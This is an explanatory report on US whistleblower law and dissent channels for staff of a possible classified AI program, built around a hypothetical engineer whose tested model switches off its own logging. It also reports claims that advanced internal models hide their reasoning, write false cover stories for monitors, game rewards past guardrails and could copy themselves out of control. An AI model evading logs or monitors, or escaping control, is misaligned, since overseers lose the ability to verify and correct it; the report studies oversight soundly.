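# Whistleblower protection and dissent channels for staff of classified AI programs

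## Who works in a classified AI program and what they might see

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A dissent channel is a formal way for staff to disagree with a decision inside their organization without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The United States government has both, including in agencies that work in secret, though Congress and the agencies created them for older problems such as fraud, unlawful surveillance and reactor safety. A state AI project is a largely secret program in which a government builds advanced AI itself or directs companies that do. Such a project would place new demands on both the laws and the channels.

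The cleared workers in a classified AI program are the employees and contractors whom the government has approved to see classified information. They would probably be the first to notice a safety problem, but they could go to prison for describing it to the wrong person. Their employer and the content of their report determine whom they may tell and whether the law protects them afterwards.

### Secrecy and the people who oversee it

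Information becomes classified when an authorized official decides that its release would harm national security. Congress has set some of the rules by statute, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, presidents have more regularly set them by executive order. The rules cover who may classify information, at what levels, who gets access, and how the information becomes public again. President Obama's 2009 order, *Executive Order 13526*, has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Top Secret covers information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

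A security clearance is the government's judgment, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. A clearance alone does not give a person access to every file at that level. Access requires eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order. A worker has a need to know only if she needs the information to do her official job, according to a government briefing booklet on the agreement hosted by the document archive The Black Vault.

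In an AI program, this would cut staff off from one another as well as from the public. An engineer who tests models might have no right to learn what a neighboring team found in the same model, or what the project's leaders heard about her own results. She might not be allowed to consult even a friend with the same clearance. She also could not keep a copy of a worrying test result at home as proof, because the order forbids staff to take classified material off the agency's premises without permission.

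Special access programs are classified programs open only to named people among those who hold clearances. The government does not publicly admit that some of them exist. Nobody outside government can say whether a state AI project would be one, but it is a fair guess, because its backers would want secrecy. If it were, an investigator or lawyer with a Top Secret clearance could still lack permission to hear the engineer's account.

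Many people in a classified AI program would be contractors, not government employees. In this field, "contractor" means either a company that does government work under contract or a person who works for one. Contractor staff often sit beside civil servants and do much the same work, but their company decides whether they keep their jobs, while the government decides whether they keep their clearances. A worker who loses a clearance usually loses the job too.

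Secret programs have overseers. An agency's inspector general investigates misconduct and receives complaints about it. Congress passed a general law on inspectors general in 1978, and they answer to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies. Both inspectors general and the committees can open inquiries without a complaint. But they can hardly ask about a failed test that nobody has mentioned, and very few people in these offices are likely to know how to read a model's test results.

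### How a state AI project might arise

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

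The commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defense orders, which requires suppliers to fill them before others. Despite the comparison with the atomic bomb, the recommendation mentions neither a government laboratory nor secrecy. If Congress followed it exactly, most of the engineers would remain company employees, so the law for contractors would matter more than the law for civil servants.

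Pressure could also come without Congress creating a new program. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defense contracts. A president who used it to monopolize computing power could effectively end the training of leading models elsewhere without nationalizing any company. It is contested whether courts and Congress would allow this, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts disagree about how likely a centralized project is. The historical comparison is also disputed, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

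As of early December 2026, no American project of this kind is publicly known. There are signs that the government and AI companies are growing closer, but not all of them suggest a move toward a secret project. Deutscher reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) that the government could become a part owner of these companies. A plan emerged in November to name more than two dozen "national champions" in AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them sell abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. Promoting exports is very different from setting up a secret laboratory and, if anything, works against it.

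Classified *use* of company models, however, is already routine. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of AI tools now running on the department's classified networks (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Intelligence agencies are customers as well. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency had been using Anthropic's Mythos 5 until the White House imposed limits in June 2026.

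The suppliers have since changed. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and, after talks failed, designated the company a supply chain risk. By September 2026, about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, according to a senior Pentagon official. Users of Maven, a military system built by Palantir, were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead of Anthropic's models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon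 supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

That dispute was about what the military may do with a model, not whether the model is safe to run, but it still affects staff. If a contract permits anything lawful, an engineer who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous cannot point to a contract term it violates.

### What staff know that nobody else does

When a company sells a model to the public, customers complain about odd behavior, academics probe for weaknesses, and reporters write about the embarrassing cases. A fault that the company missed or played down has a decent chance of becoming public. A classified model has none of these critics, and its users are cleared workers with the same duty of secrecy as the program's staff.

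The 2025 contracts give some idea of how little information reaches the public. Biddle and his outlet, The Intercept, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, to get some 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted and more than a year old. The lawsuit also revealed that the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request, as Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Test results from a special access program would be far harder to obtain than these contracts.

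Some of the dangers come before a model is released, so waiting for a release would not help either. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several that could arise while a model is still in training or in use only inside the project: a thief could steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the model could copy itself out of its developers' control, or it could speed up AI research so much that people no longer keep track. The technical teams who work directly with the model would know of such trouble first.

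Recent evidence suggests that insiders can hold safety judgments the public lacks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to the article, these models are far more powerful than anything the companies sell and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Outsiders had seen the strength of these systems mostly through by-products, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with an unreleased version of Claude.

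The report's weight is open to question because its sources are anonymous and disagree among themselves. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees accused executives of losing touch with the risks. The companies see it differently. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage. The report does show that people with direct knowledge were having a serious argument about safety, which the public could not have followed from the released products, but it does not settle whether the worried staff are right.

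Both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A state AI project would keep its models internal from the start, and its staff could not take their concerns to Axios. Company employees who tell a reporter their employer's secrets risk their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit, while cleared workers who pass on classified test results risk prosecution.

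### The engineer and the missing log

A hypothetical case shows the limits of legal protection. A cleared engineer tests models for a classified program. During one test, the model switches off its own logging, the running record that lets people check afterwards what it did. She reports this to her managers, who read her account and approve the model for internal use anyway. No law has been broken, because no statute requires the log and nobody has lied or misspent money.

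The managers may be acting in good faith. They may think a badly configured test was the cause, trust a second record that the model cannot reach, or judge that a month's delay would do more harm than the risk. The engineer thinks that a model that drops its own record under test may do so in real use, when nobody is watching for it. One incident cannot prove her right, but the way developers train these systems gives her worry some support. Mills explains that under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, more capable models get better at gaming the reward, which can include getting around safety guardrails.

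This is a harder case than fraud or illegal spying, and a more likely one. Whistleblower law is at its clearest when a worker reports a crime; a danger that breaks no rule has to pass a stiffer legal test. Her employer matters as well, so the case has three variants:

- In variant A she works for an intelligence agency, such as the National Security Agency.
- In variant B she works for the Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and some of its largest supercomputers.
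- In variant C she works for an AI company under a defense contract.

The model, the test and the managers' decision are the same in all three.

### Four things she could do

She could dissent internally by telling the project, through her managers or a dissent channel if it has one, that approving the model was a mistake, and asking it to reconsider. She would be accusing nobody, and secrecy would be no obstacle as long as her listeners had access to the program. But the people who hear her may be the ones who made the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a central AGI project to have both a formal dissent channel and stronger whistleblower protections, reasoning that staff who fear for their careers will not use a channel just because it exists.

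She could blow the whistle to an authorized recipient, a person or body, such as an inspector general, to whom a cleared worker may lawfully give classified information in a complaint. Her concern has to be of a kind the law recognizes, so disagreement alone is not enough. If the law covers her, her concern and the recipient, her report is a protected disclosure, and her employer may not punish her for it. If any of the three is not covered, she can be left without protection even if she is right about the model.

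She could resign without a legal theory or anyone's agreement, but she would still be bound to secrecy and could explain her reasons in public only in general terms. The project would also lose the person best placed to notice if the log went missing again.

She could also make an unauthorized disclosure by giving classified details to someone with no right to receive them, such as a journalist or an outside AI researcher. People call this whistleblowing too, and her motive might be the same, but the law treats it as a breach of her agreement and possibly a crime. Telling a colleague who has no need to know is also unauthorized, while telling a member of Congress may be authorized or not, depending on the route she takes.

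## Which whistleblower law covers which worker

The US Congress has written separate whistleblower laws for different groups of workers, and a worker is covered only if she belongs to one of those groups. Her group depends on her employer, the kind of post she holds and, if she works for a company, the agency it serves, not on how serious a danger she has seen. If a National Security Agency (NSA) analyst, an Army captain and an Energy Department physicist all saw the model switch off its log, three different laws would govern whether their superiors could punish them for reporting it.

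All these laws forbid reprisal, meaning a harmful action against a worker because of a protected disclosure. They differ most in who investigates violations and whether the worker can get a hearing before a judge.

### Government employees

Most civil servants rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which strengthened a law from 1978. Its core provision, section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, forbids managers to fire, demote, reassign or otherwise penalize an employee for a protected disclosure. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates complaints. If it does not obtain a remedy, the employee can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over federal jobs, and then to a federal appeals court.

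In variant B the engineer is an Energy Department employee, so she would normally have all of this, but in variant A she has none of it. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* excludes seven agencies from section 2302: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

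Congress closed that gap slowly, as *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) recounts. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (the 1998 Act) gave intelligence staff a way to take complaints to Congress but, despite its name, did not protect them from reprisal. President Obama issued the first specific protections by directive in 2012. Congress put them into statute in 2014 and extended them to contractor staff in 2018.

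That statute, section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*), currently covers the agencies listed above except the FBI, plus any unit that a president has designated as mainly an intelligence operation. Its ban therefore covers the NSA engineer, but Congress left enforcement to the president. Her agency's inspector general investigates and recommends a remedy, the head of the agency may decline it, and the statute gives her no right to sue.

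FBI employees have their own whistleblower law, section 2303 of title 5. Justice Department offices investigate their complaints, and since the end of 2022 employees have been able to take their cases on to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In July 2025, senators introduced a bill to strengthen these protections, S. 2527, and sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

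Section 1034 of title 10 covers members of the armed forces, even while they serve at an intelligence agency. It lets them take a complaint to any member of Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. DeVine points out that, unlike the 1998 Act, it has no procedure for protecting classified information in the process, which is a problem for service members whose complaints are almost entirely classified.

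### Company employees

Section 4701 of title 10 protects the staff of defense contractors, and section 4712 of title 41 protects the staff of most other federal contractors. Of the laws in this section, these two give workers the most access to a court. The contracting agency's inspector general investigates first. If the agency denies relief, or 210 days pass without it, the worker can sue her employer in federal district court and ask for a jury, which a civil servant under section 2302 cannot do.

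Neither section protects a contractor employee whose disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or who discovered the problem while working for such an agency. Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, this exception may or may not apply to the "defense contract" in variant C. The engineer can go to court if the model is for the department's logistics staff. If it is for the NSA, she has only section 3234, which covers contractor staff but does not let them sue.

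Some company staff may lack even Section 3234's protection. The exception applies to work for all 18 members of the intelligence community, including small intelligence offices inside departments such as Energy and State. Section 3234 covers contractors only if they work for an agency it names or a unit the president has designated. DeVine describes it as covering every part of the intelligence community except the FBI's. But under the law's wording, a company engineer could be covered by neither law if her office is neither named in Section 3234 nor designated by a president. A narrower 2010 ban would still protect her from reprisals for complaints to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who works across all the agencies.

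The type of agreement may matter too. For at least some of its 2025 deals with AI companies, the Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", which Congress permits for prototypes so that firms can avoid most procurement rules. Section 4701 covers contracts and grants. A company could argue that these agreements are neither, and a court might agree.

The Energy Department's laboratories complicate variant B because companies and universities run nearly all of them and employ the scientists. If the operator of Los Alamos employed the engineer, section 4712 would cover her instead of section 2302. She could also use the department's own rules for contractor staff, in part 708 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under those rules, the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates and holds a hearing, without a court trial. She generally could not use both, because a worker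 who pursues another legal remedy over the same facts cannot also use the department's procedure.

Section 5851 of title 42 protects nuclear industry workers who report violations of nuclear safety law, and it covers the Energy Department and many of its contractors. It does not protect a worker who reports a missing log on an AI model, because that does not violate nuclear safety law.

The table shows which of these laws could cover each of the three variants. B and C appear more than once because their job descriptions do not settle which law applies.

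| Worker | Law | Who investigates | Can a court hear the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies (**variant B**) | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Office of Special Counsel | Yes, on appeal from the Merit Systems Protection Board |
| Employee of a listed or designated intelligence agency (**variant A**) | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Inspector general | No right to sue |
| Company employee working for such an agency (**variant C**, if the customer is the NSA) | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Inspector general | No right to sue |
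| FBI employee | 5 U.S.C. 2303 | Justice Department offices, including its inspector general | Yes, on appeal from the Board |
| Member of the armed forces | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Defense Department or military inspector general | Only to review the decision of a military records board |
| Company employee on any other defense contract (**variant C**) | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Defense Department inspector general | Yes, with a jury |
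| Company employee on a civilian contract (**variant B**, if a laboratory's operator employs her) | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Contracting agency's inspector general | Yes, with a jury |
| Employee of an Energy Department laboratory's operator (**variant B**, as an alternative) | 10 CFR 708 | Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals | No trial; a hearing inside the department |
| Worker reporting a nuclear safety violation | 42 U.S.C. 5851 | Labor Department | Yes, on appeal, or directly if the department has not ruled within a year |

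### What S. 874 would change for contractors

A bill in Congress would remove the intelligence exceptions for company staff from sections 4701 and 4712. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 874, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, in March 2025. Under the bill, an engineer whose company works for the NSA could take her employer to court like any other contractor employee. The bill would also cover former employees who made their disclosure before they lost the job, and workers who refuse an order to break the law. Employers could not use arbitration agreements to make workers waive these rights.

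S. 874 would also ensure that no executive branch official has the authority to request a reprisal, a change that may matter as much for a state AI project. Current law forbids a contractor to punish a whistleblower even at a government official's request, unless the request is an order that leaves the company no choice and that the official has authority to give. A project manager could order the company to take the engineer off the contract, and the company could then say it only followed orders. Under the bill, the agency could propose discipline for an official who requested a reprisal.

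The bill would leave section 3234 as it is, so an NSA employee could have weaker rights than a company engineer working alongside them. This is slightly unclear, because the bill lists intelligence agencies among the "contractors" whose employees it protects, and an NSA employee might try to rely on that. The bill does not mention other transaction agreements, and it would not relax anyone's duty of secrecy. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced two months later, is a separate proposal with its own definition of an employer.

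The Senate passed S. 874 on April 29, 2026. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

### The president's power to move a unit

The president can exclude any agency, or any unit within one, from section 2302 if its "principal function" is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could try this with a new AI office in the Energy Department. If that succeeded, the engineer in variant B would come under section 3234. Reprisal against her would still be banned, but she would lose access to the Special Counsel, the Board and the appeals court.

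Since 2012 the law has required the president to exclude a unit before the disputed personnel action, so the government cannot change the rules after firing someone. But the exclusion can still come after the worker's report. The engineer could report the missing log in March, the president could exclude her office in April, and she could lose her job in May with no access to the Board.

Intelligence is not obviously the principal function of an office that builds general-purpose models, even if spy agencies are its first customers. It is less clear how closely a court would examine a president's claim that it is. The nearest recent test comes from union law. In 2025, President Trump used a similar national security power to remove many agencies from collective bargaining. Judge Paul Friedman found the order likely unlawful, but appeals courts suspended his early injunctions and one from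 California. The Ninth Circuit cited the deference courts have historically given presidents on national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Shields Federal Union Rights as Agencies Cancel Pacts*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Trump* records that Friedman ruled against the government again in a case brought by the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, and that the government appealed in December 2025. These were preliminary rulings on a different statute, so they are only weak evidence of how a court would rule in a whistleblower case.

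Section 2302 also gives the president a broader power to exclude individual positions when he finds it "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration", a finding that need not involve intelligence. Section 3234 covers units that the president excludes as intelligence operations, but not positions he excludes on this broader ground. Neither law would protect people in those positions outside the intelligence agencies.

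Where a state AI project is housed therefore determines its staff's whistleblower rights. Staff could not sue if they worked in the NSA. They could get to court if they worked in the Energy Department, but would lose that option if a president designated their unit. If Congress made the project a government corporation, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, staff would keep section 2302's ban on reprisal for whistleblowing but lose many of its other protections. The officials who choose the location will probably focus on secure buildings, computing power and which agency the president trusts, and may overlook how their choice affects whistleblower protection.

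### Schedule Policy/Career

Some civil servants can lose their coverage when their own posts are reclassified. Schedule Policy/Career is a category for career posts that the administration considers "policy-influencing". President Trump created it in 2020 as Schedule F, President Biden revoked it, and Trump restored it in January 2025. People in these posts serve at will and cannot appeal a firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

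They also lose their statutory whistleblower protection. Section 2302 excludes positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", the same phrase that defines the new schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the Office of Special Counsel investigates reprisals only for positions the section covers. Section 3234 has the same gap for government employees in intelligence agencies. Instead, the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the civil service, told agencies in a February 2026 rule to write internal policies against reprisal. A worker who suffers reprisal would then depend for protection on the agency she accuses.

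On June 3, 2026, the president moved the first employees into the schedule, about 8,000 people in more than 4,800 positions, according to Bednar's analysis of the order's 229-page appendix in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The Defense Department was among the agencies with the most transfers. About 97% of the positions were at the top grade of the ordinary pay scale or above, and many were supervisory, but the list also included scientists such as epidemiologists. The administration had originally estimated 50,000 employees. Bednar suspects it began with a small, senior group to improve its chances in court. *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Government Executive, 2026) reported that agencies were preparing a second round by August.

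The administration argues that managers cannot remove bad staff. The order, published in the Federal Register (2026), cites findings that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. That is a problem for any program that handles dangerous technology, and it supports making dismissal easier, but it does not explain why these employees should also lose their protection against reprisal. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Everett Kelley, president of the largest federal employees' union, said that people who once felt comfortable reporting waste and fraud would now be "afraid for their jobs if they speak out".

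An engineer who runs tests would probably not have been in the first group, but her managers and the head of the testing team, who would decide whether to escalate her complaint, might have been. A later round could include her too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's reading of "policy" extends to people who view or circulate nonpublic policy proposals. In a state AI project, a test report that recommends for or against using a model might count as such a proposal.

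Lawsuits that had been on hold until the president named positions resumed after the June order. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on June 24, the plaintiffs argue that Congress meant the exclusion for political appointees, not career staff. The schedule was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

### Could a founding statute override all this?

Congress could write protections into the law that creates the project, and they would apply wherever the project was housed. It has the power to do so for ordinary staff. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can take back the authority over the civil service that it has given the president. Congress has also rewritten the intelligence whistleblower rules several times since 1998.

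However, there might be no founding law to which whistleblower protections could be added. The U.S.-China commission wanted Congress to establish its AI program, but a president could set up much of it using existing agencies, money and defense contracts. Adding protections afterwards is slow. Edward Snowden, a contractor employee at the NSA who leaked classified documents in 2013, said the official channels did not protect people in his position. According to DeVine's history, Congress did not give intelligence contractors specific protection against reprisal until January 2018, four and a half years after the leak. At the present pace of AI development, the whole project could take less time than that.

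If the statute simply gave staff "the rights of federal employees under section 2302", it would also adopt that section's exclusions, including the president's power to exclude the unit by designation. To protect staff reliably, the statute would have to explicitly cover the project's workers, including contractors, override that presidential power, and send complaints to someone outside the project.

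The administration has also been firing some officials directly under Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, and argues that civil service law cannot prevent this. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in October 2026, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). In early December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Both are trial court decisions, and the Supreme Court may rule differently.

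Even if the president's lawyers win, the engineer may have little to fear from this argument. In its February rule, the Office of Personnel Management distinguished officers, who hold significant government authority under the Constitution, from employees, and claimed only that Congress has little power to protect officers. Someone who tests models is almost certainly an employee, and a company's staff do not hold government office. The argument is a greater threat to the project's director, and perhaps to a senior safety official with the authority to stop a model's release.

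## Which safety concerns count as protected

Since the engineer cannot point to a broken law, her concern has to meet one of two tests.

Under the 1998 Act, intelligence staff may take a serious problem to Congress if it counts as an "urgent concern." Workers may report a "substantial and specific danger" without reprisal even if nobody broke a law. These are separate tests, so a report that qualifies for Congress may not protect the worker from punishment, and a protected report may not qualify for Congress.

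### What makes a concern urgent

Congress defined "urgent concern" in three separate provisions, including the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. The main part of the definition covers a "serious or flagrant" problem, abuse, violation or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal "intelligence activity". The problem must also be a matter of national security and must not be "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters".

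A "problem" or "deficiency" is enough for a concern to qualify, even if nobody has broken a law. A model that can turn off the logs of its own actions plausibly has a deficiency, and a serious one if staff rely on those logs to catch its mistakes.

The definition also covers false statements to Congress, the deliberate withholding of important facts about an intelligence activity, and reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. Nobody has lied in the engineer's case so far. But if the project's leaders later assured the intelligence committees that every model keeps a complete log, and left out her test, she could report that they had misled Congress. They would have difficulty dismissing that report as a difference of opinion about policy.

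### Is a training run an intelligence activity?

The narrowest official reading of "intelligence activity" comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies generally follow. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed a foreign leader, in a telephone call, for help with his re-election. In *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the office concluded that this was not an urgent concern. It read "intelligence activity" to mean intelligence-gathering, counterintelligence and intelligence operations by the intelligence agencies. It also cited Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on those agencies, which defines intelligence activities as everything the order authorizes them to do.

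On that reading, a training run seems to fit poorly, because an agency that trains a general-purpose model is building a tool, much as it might build a data center, rather than gathering intelligence. If the Energy Department trains the model, the work falls outside even the executive order's broader definition, because most of that department is not an intelligence agency.

The engineer's lawyer could answer that the order's definition depends on who is acting, whether or not the work resembles spying. If the NSA trains a model under its own authority to help its own analysts, the training is an intelligence agency's activity, and a fault in the model is a problem with the "operation" of that activity. The 2019 complaint was about a president's diplomacy, and the Office of Legal Counsel stressed that the alleged misconduct came from outside the intelligence agencies, whereas the engineer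 is complaining about work inside one. The opinion also relied partly on wording that limited the definition to activities under the Director of National Intelligence, which Congress has since deleted.

The lawyer's argument is probably the better one in variant A, especially once analysts start using the model, because analyzing intelligence is plainly an intelligence activity. The argument is much weaker in variant B, and also in variant C if the model is for the Defense Department's logistics staff. However, if a president designated the Energy Department's AI office as an intelligence unit, the engineer would lose her access to the Merit Systems Protection Board but gain the 1998 Act's route to Congress, which the U.S. Code opens to staff of designated units.

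### Is a disputed risk estimate a difference of opinion?

The managers could say that they considered the engineer's account and reached a different judgment. They had to weigh a small, uncertain risk against the harm from delay, and how much risk the government should accept is a policy question. Official guidance supports them. According to DeVine, the Director of National Intelligence's office tells staff that whistleblower protections do not extend to policy disputes or "management disagreements". The phrase "management disagreements" is broader than anything in the statutory definition, and it closely describes the engineer's situation.

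Her best reply is that the statute excludes only opinions about *public policy*, such as whether the government should use AI to analyze intercepted messages. Whether this model will switch off its log again is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it yet, and more tests could settle much of the disagreement about it.

The legislative history partly supports her. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), the report accompanying the original bill, explains the exclusion only by saying that it "reflects the jurisdiction of the intelligence committees". This suggests that the committee wanted to keep general policy disputes away from committees that oversee intelligence, but it does not suggest that it wanted to exclude technical warnings because experts disagreed about them. However, the explanation is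 a single sentence, and it was not written with estimates of how a machine might behave in mind.

How she writes the complaint may therefore matter a great deal. If she writes "The project should not have approved this model," the reply can be that she disagrees with a decision. She would be describing a deficiency if she wrote "The model disabled its log during a test, nobody has established why, and analysts are now using it." An inspector general, who decides whether a concern is urgent, could easily treat the two versions differently even though the facts are the same.

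### The danger test

The laws for civil servants, intelligence staff and contractors all protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The leading case on this phrase is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board. The case interprets section 2302, so it applies most directly to variant B. Judges and inspectors general would probably look to it in the other variants too, because the wording is the same.

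Teresa Chambers was chief of the U.S. Park Police, which patrols federal parks and parkways around Washington. In late 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. Her superiors placed her on leave and later fired her. The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the firing. According to a 2008 Federal Circuit ruling, the Board treated her remarks as a policy disagreement "over which reasonable minds might differ".

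The judges rejected that approach. The Board had borrowed it from the rule for reports of gross mismanagement, which are protected only if the mismanagement is beyond reasonable debate. A report of danger does not have to meet that standard, and it can be protected even if it involves a policy decision. In 2010 the Federal Circuit held that at least one of Chambers's statements was protected. She had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four.

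The judges considered three main factors. The likelihood and timing of the harm affect whether a danger is "specific", and its severity affects whether the danger is "substantial".

**Likelihood.** The judges wrote that a danger does not qualify if it could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions". Chambers met this requirement because the accidents had already happened. The engineer has only one odd test result. For anyone to get hurt, the model would have to drop its log in real use, do something harmful while unobserved, and get past any other safeguards the project has. A skeptical judge could call each of those steps speculative.

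More testing would help her with the first step. Suppose she repeats the test 200 times and the model drops its log once. If cleared staff start 1,000 sessions with it every day, and it behaves in use as it does in tests, about five sessions a day will go unrecorded. But an unrecorded session harms nobody by itself, so she would still need evidence about what the model might do during one. She may also be unable to run more tests if her managers have closed the matter.

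**Timing.** Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future. This factor favors her, because the project has approved the model and the danger begins as soon as people use it. A colleague who warned that next year's model would be uncontrollable would have a weaker case, since the judges also noted that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify. This is a problem for AI safety, because the most useful warning may come before training starts.

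The nature of the harm depends on what the model does. A missing log is a nuisance if the model schedules truck repairs, but it could lead to deaths if the model can change software on military networks. The engineer should name the system, the people at risk and how the harm would reach them, because the Board has refused to protect warnings of an "ill-defined peril" that involve no particular person, place or thing. In a special access program, though, she may not know where the model will go after it leaves her team.

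The harm must also be to public health or safety. A model that quietly corrupts intelligence reports, or leaks its own weights to a foreign government, could gravely damage national security without obviously threatening anyone's health. An employee who reported this would have to explain how that damage would eventually endanger people, which makes the danger look more remote.

### Why an unprecedented harm is hard to fit

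According to the Federal Circuit, the successful cases involved either past harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. For example, one worker had coughed up blood after sandblasting, and another had breathed missile residue that irritated his eyes and nose. Employees can't point to past injuries like these when they warn about a kind of accident that has never happened.

Two of the cases are closer to the engineer's because they also involved warnings about inadequate safeguards. In one, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. In the other, a designer of body armor warned that real mines were far more powerful than the ones his superiors had told him to design for.

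The comparison is limited. The ruling for the nuclear employee established only that the Board could hear her case. The harm that nuclear material and land mines do to people was also already well known, whereas experts may disagree about whether an advanced AI model can cause the harm at all. The engineer therefore has to defend the theory as well as the facts.

The three factors are also hard to apply to harms that are very large but unlikely. Suppose a careful analyst estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths, which most safety engineers would take very seriously. But a judge who looked at likelihood first might call the danger improbable and stop there. The Federal Circuit described the factors as guides and did not rule out letting an enormous harm make up for a low probability. However, it gave no method for doing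 so, and the successful cases it listed did not depend on that reasoning.

The engineer would have a respectable case if the model had access to something dangerous and she could show that the fault recurs. With only one test and no knowledge of how the project will use the model, she would probably lose.

### What reasonable belief forgives

The engineer has to show that she reasonably believed her information was evidence of a substantial and specific danger, but she does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The judges in *Chambers* asked whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

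Under this standard, a report based on an honest mistake can still be protected. If it later turned out that a badly configured test had caused the missing log, her report would still count, provided her belief was reasonable when she made it. She is also not expected to know facts she could not readily have found out. If the project kept a second record that the model could not reach, in a compartment she had no permission to enter, its existence should not count against her. If her managers had told her about that record, she would need a reason to think it inadequate.

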